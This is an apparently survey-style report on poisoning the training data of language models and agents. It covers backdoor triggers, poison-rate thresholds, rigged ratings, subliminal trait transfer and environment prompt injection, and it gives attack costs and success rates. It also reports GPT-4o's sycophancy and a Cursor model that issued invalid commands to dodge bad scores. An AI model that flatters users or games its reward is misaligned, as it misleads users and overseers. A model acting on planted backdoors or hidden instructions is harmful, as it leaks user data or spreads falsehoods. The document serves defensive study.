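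This test covered only one subject and used poison rates that no outsider could reach in a web crawl. The type of question also mattered a lot. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended questions, the model named Catholicism as its favourite more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for 5,000 answers to more constrained questions. Still, the test's result is hard to reconcile with a rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters.

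### A theory of when each applies

A mathematical model from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, suggests how both findings could be right. It concerns a different kind of harm, the general loss of quality on clean text. The researchers define the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity compared with an identical model trained without poison. In their own pretraining runs, it roughly followed a power law:

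Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, as a share of tokens, and C and the exponent a are constants fitted to the data. If poison shifted a well-trained model smoothly away from its best settings, a would normally be 2, because near an optimum the damage grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time.

To explain this, the researchers analysed a much simpler learner, a form of linear regression that can be solved exactly. It learns P separate facts from D examples, each of which concerns one fact. On average, εD/P poisoned examples concern any given fact. Some clean examples carry far more information than others. The chance that an example's weight exceeds t is t^(−q), so extreme examples are more common when q is small. The learner limits the influence of any one example with a cap, τ. A higher cap preserves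 more of the information in the rare, high-weight examples, but it also gives poisoned examples more influence.

When each fact has only a few examples, the damage is approximately

K × τ^(−q) + C × ε × τ²

The first term is the clean information lost to the cap and the second is the harm from poison (K and C are constants). The best cap balances the two, at τ proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), which leaves damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). When every fact has a great many examples, the damage is instead proportional to

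(A × τ^(−(q−1)) + B × ε × τ)²

with A and B again constant, and the best cap leaves damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, the exponent is 1/2 when examples are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful, so removing 99% of the poison would cut the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. When there are few examples per fact, a single poisoned one can outweigh all the clean ones, and the poison rate only determines how many facts are affected. When there are many, clean data dilutes the poison on every fact, so the effect depends on the share of examples that are poisoned.

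A secret trigger is like a fact with no clean examples. A billion more pages about cooking or football do not contradict what the poison teaches about the trigger, so the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents. The slant in *Phantom Transfer* competes with clean answers to the same sort of everyday question, so doubling both the slanted and clean answers leaves their ratio unchanged. This is only an analogy, since Halder and colleagues did not measure attack success. Their poison also affects facts at random, whereas a real attacker can choose the subject.

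If this explanation is right, the number could also matter without a trigger, provided that clean text on the point is scarce. Graf and colleagues ran pretraining experiments that allow a rough check. They tried to make models prefer one company to a rival, such as Citroën to Renault, by adding short questions and answers that praised the preferred company. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

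Their models had from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poisoning 0.01% of the smallest model's training tokens, or 260,000 tokens, shifted its preference by 9.5 percentage points. Poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens for a model with 709 million parameters, or 284,000 tokens, shifted its preference by 11.1 points. The poisoned share differed tenfold, but similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects. At ten times these rates, about 2.6 million poisoned tokens shifted the smallest model's preference by 18.6 points, and about 2.8 million shifted the larger model's by 17.6.

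Model size complicates the comparison because larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could be cancelling out the dilution. Souly and colleagues' main experiment has the same problem, but their fine-tuning tests avoid it by using a single model.

### False medical claims

In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues studied poisoning in medicine, where false claims compete with plenty of accurate text. They replaced a small part of the Pile, a public training dataset, with AI-written medical misinformation and trained models on the result. The attack used no trigger, so any patient who asked a medical question could receive a false answer.

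In one experiment, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens increased harmful content in the models' answers by 4.8%. That was a million tokens out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles attacking vaccines, which cost $5 to generate. The effect is modest compared with a backdoor that works half the time, but it reaches ordinary users. The poisoned models also scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

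The researchers estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data, so the estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned articles instead, 2,000 would still be enough. The theory above favours the researchers' assumption for a subject as heavily discussed as vaccines, but the experiment did not test it. The attack would cost under $100 in either case.

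### Whether clean post-training removes the poison

Early evidence was mixed on whether post-training, which developers control more closely, removes the effects of poisoned pretraining data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks left measurable effects after post-training, including gibberish and a shift in preferences. The exception was a backdoor meant to make models obey harmful requests.

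*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can last. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's Claude to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. It was most persistent in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Because the researchers had full control over the fine-tuning, their result shows how persistent a deliberately built backdoor can be, but not what stray documents in a web crawl can do.

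Post-training seems to remove opinions planted in pretraining fairly well. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, poison shifted the preferences of the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11 to 19 points, depending on the dose. After supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data, only 2 to 3 points remained. The test used just 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies, so this remainder may be noise. Smaller models kept more of the bias. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the 65-million-parameter model retained about 40% of its shift, compared with less than 15% for the largest model.

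The agent backdoors behaved in the opposite way. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate over 32 tries was 30% after pretraining, 92% after supervised fine-tuning, and about the same after preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Clean fine-tuning made the attack work better because it taught the model to issue commands, which let it act on what it had learned about the trigger. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the danger.

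One likely reason for the difference is that post-training data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which cover some of the situations where a planted opinion would show. But it contains no examples of the trigger followed by correct behaviour, so nothing in it directly contradicts the backdoor.

The effect also depends on how the poison is written. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, produced the 92.7%. Imitation chat transcripts that showed an assistant responding to the trigger reached only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean chats overwrite a habit of responding more easily than they correct a false belief. The prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like normal documentation. But the effects of plain text do not always last longer. When Graf and colleagues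 removed the "User" and "Assistant" labels from their poison, the effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

Post-training can also remove a backdoor when it happens to target the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took models with the German-switching backdoor and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English, without using the trigger. In Pythia, this reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples reduced it below 30%. The exception in Zhang and colleagues' results fits this pattern, because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that the remedy is less reliable in large models. It also requires the developer to anticipate the unwanted behaviour, which is easier for rudeness or dangerous advice than for one particular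 command among thousands of legitimate ones.

Further training on general clean data removes a backdoor slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the backdoor faded gradually, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier batches. In Llama, continued fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. These results suggest that the effects of poison from early in a long training run may fade before release, but an attacker whose documents are scattered throughout the crawl avoids this problem.

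### What nobody has tested at full scale

The largest model in these pretraining experiments has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many, and the leading commercial models are much larger than either model. In Olmo 3's corpus, 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens. Their results suggest this might still be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but extending the trend that far is a guess.

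The ratio of training data to parameters adds to the uncertainty. Souly and colleagues trained their models on at most 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was trained on more than 800. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant across model sizes because larger models learn more from each one, the result may not hold for a small model trained on an enormous corpus.

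Larger models may be more vulnerable to agent backdoors. In experiments with a fixed poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoors' success rose steadily from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. The runs with fewer documents showed no such clear trend. With 50,000 documents and the rare-character trigger, the success rate over 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and the results are too erratic for either the number of documents or their share to predict the outcome.

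The experiments also leave out the further training on selected text that Olmo 3 went through before post-training. That training could weaken the poison's effect by adding better data, or reinforce it if some of the poisoned documents pass the selection. The agent backdoor reproduces one memorised command, so it is still unknown whether pretraining poison could teach a coding agent to insert a different, well-hidden flaw into each program it edits.

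## Training on what end users write, click and rate

Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) says the company prepared its chatbot Tay for abuse by building filters, running user studies with varied groups and stress-testing the bot before putting it on Twitter, but made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The post does not explain the oversight. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson who blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The article says Tay began by parroting users and later produced offensive conversation of its own.

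These are separate failures. Repeating what someone types involves no learning, and a better output filter could have stopped it. Offensive remarks that nobody dictated suggest that the messages had changed the bot. Tay's website had advertised this as a feature with the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Because Tay learned during its conversations, nobody had time to check the messages first.

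Most operators now save user data and train on it later. They know more about this data than about a web page because each message, vote or click comes from an account. The operator can see when the account was opened, what else it has been used for and how much data it has contributed, and can stop accepting data from it.

### What one account can change

In a saved conversation, the user writes the requests and the model writes the answers. The user therefore controls less of the training text than a website owner, who writes every word that a crawler copies, but can still steer the model towards a particular answer. A saved conversation normally changes the model only at the next training run. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) examines a riskier design, in which a chat service updates a small add-on to the model after every query and keeps it until the session ends. The paper concludes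 that operators need to check queries before the model learns from them.

Users can only rate an answer as good or bad, but they choose which answers to rate, and training on their ratings makes similar answers more or less likely for everyone.

Corrections and other reactions also serve as ratings. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to the model's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor tracks, for example, whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends an annoyed follow-up. Each round of training uses billions of tokens from such interactions, so one programmer has very little influence.

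Clicks carry the least information and are the easiest to fake in bulk. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and learns every day from which suggestions people click. A fake click can promote only something the site has already displayed, which limits what an attacker can teach the model.

Federated learning gives each participant much more power. Phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to its parameters, which a central server combines. This keeps the raw data private, but the operator cannot inspect it, and a dishonest participant can send back any numbers at all. To limit the effect of extreme updates, operators can take the median, or drop the highest and lowest values before averaging. A rule called Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours.

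These rules depend on most participants being honest. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) simulated ten honest hospitals and added fake ones. With ten fakes, the median produced a model no better than guessing, and Krum and trimming did even worse. Another defence, which ignores participants whose updates are too similar, worked against 15 fakes until each fake added random noise to its updates. The fakes' updates then differed more from one another than those of the real hospitals, which had all learned from similar patients. These statistical defences did not remove the need to check participants' identities before admitting them.

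### Planting behaviour through ratings

Developers often use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an answer. The reward model then scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested what a dishonest hired rater could do to this process. They took about 42,500 comparisons from an open Anthropic dataset, added a secret word to some of the requests, and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one.

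Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the secret word was present, a reward model with 13 billion parameters gave the safer answer the higher score 45% of the time, down from 76%. Without the word, it still did so 75% of the time.

Passing the backdoor on to the language model was harder and required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. Poisoning 3% was enough when the attack covered a single topic or the reinforcement learning went through the data twice. The researchers assumed that nobody checked the ratings. In the dataset they used, the same person wrote each request and judged the answers. They suggest giving these jobs to different people, so that whoever writes the secret word cannot also choose the preferred answer.

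In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with only an ordinary user's access, who can write prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker gets the model to make a false statement some of the time and upvotes it whenever it appears. In the main experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. Before the attack, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Each test had two options, so a model that answered at random would choose the false claim 50% of the time, and the 51% result may mean only that the attack made the model unsure.

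The attack on facts mostly failed when the researchers asked open questions. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the model gave the false claim in only 16% of its answers. The attack was more effective at making the model write insecure code. When 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended tests. This is probably because the model could already write code without the check, so the ratings only had to make it do so more often.

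The training method also made a large difference. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from individual votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect on the false claim was 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open answers. This is much weaker than the KTO results, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

In a test with fake financial news, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 clean ones. The model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned ratings. As with clean text in pretraining, the clean ratings did little to counter the poisoned ones because they did not contradict the headlines.

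A theoretical result shows what honest ratings can do when they bear on the same point as the false ones. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analysed a simplified system that learns from K comparisons, at most C of which an attacker has reversed. Leaving out smaller terms, its total shortfall from the best possible behaviour is at most proportional to

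(d/κ) × √(K/α) + d × C/(κ × α)

Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, κ reflects how clearly people's choices reveal their preferences, and α is the share of worst outcomes that the system is meant to guard against. The first term is the loss that normally comes from learning from limited data. The second is the harm from the attack, which grows in proportion to C but does not depend on K. The average harm per comparison therefore shrinks as honest comparisons accumulate, and a limit on C also limits the total damage. The guarantee is weaker for cautious systems. The attack term is 20 times as large for a system that concentrates on its worst 5% of outcomes as for one that weighs all outcomes equally.

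Defences for ratings collected in advance are less developed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that most of them deal with random errors rather than deliberate falsification. Attackers have difficulties too, because a false preference affects the final model indirectly and in ways that are hard to predict, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

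### How a cap changes the number of accounts

Hillel and colleagues' attack needs only one user because nothing stops that user from voting hundreds of times. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a simple formula for the effect of a cap. The paper is about Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by asking visitors to compare anonymous answers, but the arithmetic also applies to ratings used for training. If an attacker needs N votes and each account can cast at most m,

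accounts needed = N/m, rounded up

The operator could also train on a random tenth of the ratings it receives. An attacker who needs to get 100 poisoned ratings into the training set, as in the fake-news test, would then have to submit about 1,000.

| Cap per account | Accounts needed if all ratings are used | Accounts needed if one in ten is used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 200 |
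| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the operator requires a phone number and each verified account costs the attacker $2, a cap of 5 raises the total price of the accounts from $2 to $40, or to $400 with sampling. That would deter a prankster but not a company that wants to damage a rival.

A strict cap on votes per user discards ratings from the most active honest users, so the leaderboard paper suggests basing the cap on normal use, such as the median number of votes per user. A strict cap also makes individual attackers harder to recognise, because 100 accounts with one vote each look more ordinary than one account with 100 votes.

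*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that the number of votes an attacker needs rises roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. But in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) improved a model's position by adding only hundreds of rigged votes to about 1.7 million real ones. This worked because any vote on that site can affect the rank of every model.

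Since one person can run many accounts, an operator may also want to cap contributions from a whole network or organisation. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) tested caps per network, site and contributor on statistical estimates of cause and effect. Together, the caps reduced the shift an attacker could produce by 60% when the researchers kept the supporting models fixed, but by only 8.8% when they refitted those models on the poisoned data, as would happen in practice. The maximum number of poisoned records from any one contributor fell from five to one, but forcing an attacker to use more contributors does not necessarily make the attack much weaker.

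### Reputation, coordination and delay

An operator can give new accounts little or no weight until they have built up a history. Attackers can respond by buying old accounts or by behaving well for a while. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates how much harm an attacker can do while keeping a good reputation. The operator compares each rater with a reference score and reduces the weight of those who stray too far from it. Let σ be the average error of an honest rater, and suppose the reference is about as accurate. To keep their weight, attackers must stay within σ of the reference on average, and the reference is itself off by about σ, so

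bias ≤ 2σ

The paper's conclusion that such an attacker is effectively harmless seems too optimistic. Honest raters' errors largely cancel out because some ratings are too high and others too low, but a coordinated group can push every rating the same way. If honest raters are typically off by half a star, the group can inflate each rating by a full star. With a tenth of the total weight, it would raise the average by a tenth of a star.

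Operators can find coordinated accounts by looking for voting patterns that would be very unlikely from honest users. In the Chatbot Arena simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favourite model was not involved, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. Adding noise to the published ranking exposed the second group but made the ranking less accurate. A chatbot operator has an easier task because it doesn't need to publish how its users vote.

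A delay between collecting data and training on it gives these checks time to work. OpenAI learned how long a problem can take to appear when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. No attacker was involved, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this reward and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

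The company began the rollout on a Thursday and recognised the problem by Sunday. Cursor releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, so it could release about 14 versions in three days. But a delay can make training less effective because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, training works better on reactions to the current model than on reactions to an older one.

### Testing the new model, and whom to believe

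The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance calls for validation every time user feedback enters a model. The usual method is to run the new model and the previous one through the same fixed tests. OpenAI did this in April 2025, and the results looked good because none of the tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the model and liked it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had contributed to the sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

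A poisoned model can also pass fixed tests. In Hillel and colleagues' main experiment, the poisoned model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed. An operator could add test questions on any subjects that drew an unusual number of votes in the latest batch, since a poisoner has to concentrate votes on the target.

The GPT-4o episode is also a reason to treat expert and public ratings separately. Members of the public can judge whether an answer is clear or pleasant, but many can't tell whether a drug dose is right or code is secure. An operator could use public votes to choose which conversations experts review, and let only the experts' verdicts affect training on facts and safety.

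Sensible cleaning rules can backfire when a model keeps learning from its users. Cursor originally discarded examples in which its model Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

### Personal data in user logs

User logs contain things that people would not put on a public web page, such as medical questions, complaints about colleagues and passwords pasted by mistake. Consent solves only part of this problem, because a user who asks about a sister's illness can agree to the use of the conversation without the sister having any say.

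According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, and does not use incognito chats to improve its models. Since October 2025, users have had to choose whether to allow training in order to keep using Claude. If they allow it, Anthropic may keep their data in de-identified form for up to five years, compared with 30 days if they do not. For business products, Anthropic may train on chats if the customer allows it or if someone sends feedback. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which runs to July 2026, says consumers can still control whether their conversations are used to improve its models.

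Ratings are an easily overlooked source of training data. When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. OpenAI has also trained on ChatGPT ratings, including for the GPT-4o update.

Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team. Any developer that does this needs to vet the data carefully, because many flagged conversations are likely to come from hostile users. *Rapid Poison* (2026) showed that poisoning 1% of the data used to retrain a safety filter can make it block harmless requests.

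Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using the feedback. This protects users, but caps and reputation scores depend on knowing which account sent each contribution. An operator that wants both the privacy and the controls can apply the controls before removing the ID, or replace the ID with a random code that stays the same for each account. The code would also let the operator find an attacker's other contributions later.

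Removing the ID does not remove names or addresses from the text. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Such tools fairly easily find card numbers, which follow a fixed format, but a phrase like "the only dentist in our village" has no fixed format and can identify someone just as well. A tool that catches 99% of phone numbers would leave 100,000 in logs that contain 10 million. A stricter tool would miss fewer but would also delete more harmless numbers, such as drug doses and part numbers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance suggests masking, which replaces real details with realistic false ones so that the text remains useful for training.

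A model may memorise whatever the tools miss. In 2020 a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in only one training document. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding noise during training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. This can also limit the damage one attacker can do by poisoning the data, although the protection weakens as the attacker adds accounts. The noise makes the model less accurate.

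Users who change their minds can delete a conversation. Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days and does not use it for future training. Deleting a conversation, like deleting a web page, does not change models already trained on it.

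## Bought or downloaded datasets and data made by other models

Someone who buys or downloads a dataset usually knows only what the supplier wrote about it, whereas an operator that trains on its own users' data at least knows which account each item came from. The supplier may have got much of the data from somebody else, and a growing share of such data is generated by other models.

### Dataset hubs

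A dataset hub is a website where people publish datasets for others to download. On Hugging Face, the best-known one, anyone with an account can upload a dataset and write its description, and nobody has to confirm that the description is true. The site keeps old versions, so a user can request a specific one, but a training program that specifies only the dataset's name gets the newest version on the day it runs.

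Hubs scan uploads for malware, which protects the downloader's computer but doesn't detect wrong medical answers or a trigger in 200 of 50,000 examples. Some malware also gets through. Supply-chain guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners cites 2025 research in which sharing platforms' checks failed to flag model files containing malicious code. In one case that February, the security firm ReversingLabs found two such models on Hugging Face. The files were in an unusual format and slightly broken, so the scanner missed the malicious code, which could still run.

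A dataset's uploader can poison it from the start, and someone who steals the uploader's password can poison it later. Account names can also change hands, like the expired domains described earlier. In September 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that after an author deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could register the old name and publish different models at the same address. They demonstrated this with models, but datasets have the same kind of address.

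An attacker may not need to break into any system to poison a dataset. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker contributing poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers already trust. Publishers often build new collections by merging older ones, so the examples can spread to datasets whose users have never heard of the original. A cryptographic hash doesn't help here because, as the agencies point out, it shows that a file matches what the source published but can't detect changes made before publication.

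### Brokers and labelling firms

Data brokers sell data they have collected, licensed or bought. A broker's supplier may be a hospital, a publisher, an app maker or another broker, and the buyer typically sees a description and a sample before paying. A sample is useful for finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 250 of a million records are poisoned, a buyer who reads 1,000 at random has a 22% chance of seeing at least one, and may not recognise it.

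Labelling firms sell work done by people, often freelancers or employees of a subcontractor. The client writes instructions, and the firm divides the job into small tasks. To check quality, firms mix in questions with known answers, give the same item to several people, or have senior workers review a sample. These checks work well against carelessness, but a dishonest worker can pass them by answering honestly except on the few items that matter to the attack.

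Suppose three workers label each item and the majority decides. If one person secretly controls a share a of the accounts, and the firm assigns items at random, that person controls the outcome for

3a²(1 − a) + a³

of the items. With 5% of the accounts, this is about 0.7%, or 725 items in a dataset of 100,000. If only one worker labelled each item, it would be 5,000. The attacker can't choose which items arrive, so hitting one particular subject is harder than these numbers suggest. But many jobs for language models ask workers to write an answer, and then there is no majority to take.

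Labelling firms also hold information that would help an attacker. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest, had kept confidential project documents for clients including Google and Meta in online files that anyone with the link could open. Leaking a document does not alter any training data, but an outsider can learn from labellers' instructions what reviewers look for.

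Clients who pay for human work sometimes receive work done with a language model. In a small 2023 study, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on a paid summarising task had used a language model.

### Teachers, students and hidden traits

Most machine-made training data is produced deliberately. In a process called distillation, a stronger "teacher" model writes examples and a "student" model trains on them, which is much cheaper than hiring experts. The student can learn from the teacher's finished text or from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, if the developer has access to them.

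A teacher model's visible mistakes pass to the student trained on its output, and a developer can look for them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a trait can also pass through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies without showing it the instruction about cats. In some cases, when asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" much more often than it did before training.

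In the original experiments, the effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, meaning that both started from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose that a small change Δ to the base model's parameters gave the teacher its trait. Let J(x) describe how the base model's output on an input x responds to small changes in its parameters, so that the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, then

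(student's step) · Δ ≈ η × average of |J(x)Δ|²

where η depends on the size of the step. The right-hand side can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student therefore moves towards the teacher's change, as long as that change affects the outputs at all. A student with a different base responds to parameter changes differently, so the argument no longer applies.

In many experiments, however, the teacher gets its trait only from an instruction, and its parameters are the same as the student's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. The student learns a similar vector. When the vector was removed from the teacher while it wrote the training numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the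 student. Models represent concepts differently, so a vector that stands for "cats" in one may be useless in another.

A shared base model now looks helpful for subliminal learning but not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of student models on number sequences and compared them with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. They counted how many students favoured the target animal more than every control did.

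| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. So the effect between unrelated models is real but usually tiny. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, with no consistent advantage for a shared base. This is easier to explain, because the probabilities include a raised value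 for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all the student's parameters instead of training a small add-on, while Tang and colleagues still saw it in a small Pythia model. The effect also depends on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

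This fragility offers dataset buyers some reassurance, but many developers build on the same few open-weight models, so an attacker could guess the base. When a company trains a new version of its model on the old version's output, the two may also share a base unintentionally. Traits learned from text can affect images too. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) connected a student trained on number sequences to an image generator, which then drew the teacher's favourite animal more often. Ordinary prose can carry traits between model families more easily than numbers can, as the slanted answers in *Phantom Transfer* did.

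Filtering cannot remove a trait that no individual example shows. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for it in the student's parameters instead. They have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, fine-tune a copy of the base model on each, and record how the parameters change. The skills learned differ from task to task, while the hidden trait should appear in every copy to about the same degree. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

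S⁻¹ × (average parameter change)

where S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by its inverse plays down whatever varies and leaves what is consistent. Exaggerating the model's change along this direction made it bring up the animal in unrelated conversations, which told the researchers what the trait was. They could then remove it with almost no loss of ability on the tasks.

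This is more useful than earlier defences, which required knowing the trait beforehand. But the method was tested only on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model, and it needs several datasets from the same teacher. It also always produces some direction, so a person still has to judge whether that direction represents a trait or a harmless shared skill.

### Records of agents at work

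Developers train AI agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and what it did next. People used to produce many of these by hand. Now developers often have a teacher agent browse websites or use software, then train a cheaper student agent on its traces. The student may therefore learn from whatever the teacher encountered.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor through this process. In every case, the backdoor leaked the user's information to an outside server. They used two sets of tasks, one involving a shop's customer-service tools and the other browsing websites.

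The attacker can add poisoned traces directly to the dataset. For the customer-service agent, 100 poisoned traces among about 4,000 clean ones (2.5%) gave an attack success rate of 97%. The rate fell to 1% with 80 poisoned traces and to zero with 40. Attacking the browsing agent took more poisoned examples. The success rate was 99% with 454 of them (a poison rate of 1%), and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. The poisoned agents completed their normal tasks about as well as clean ones.

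The attacker can instead publish a model that already contains the backdoor and wait for others to build on it. Fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples left the attack success rate above 90% for customer service and at 100% for browsing.

The third method, which Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, requires no access to the dataset or the model. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, the teacher agent obeys them while collecting traces, and the student learns from those traces to do the same. With 5% of the customer-service traces poisoned this way, the student followed the hidden instructions in 100% of tests, up from 17% before training. For browsing, poisoning 2.3% of the examples raised the rate from 41% to 92%, even though the poisoned traces had passed two rounds of automated checks by other models.

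The trigger in these last tests was the full text of the hidden instructions, so they show only that the student falls much more readily for a familiar trick. This is weaker than showing that a secret phrase can make an otherwise resistant agent misbehave. Even so, a prompt injection that would normally affect one session can damage every agent trained on the record of that session.

Four existing guard models, which are trained to flag unsafe content, did badly when the researchers ran them over the training data. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned traces. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service data, mainly because shops handle addresses and card numbers. The hidden instructions in the environment-poisoned web traces were easier to spot, and AprielGuard found 69% of these traces with no false alarms. Removing them would still have left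 more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, above the 225 at which direct poisoning began to have some effect.

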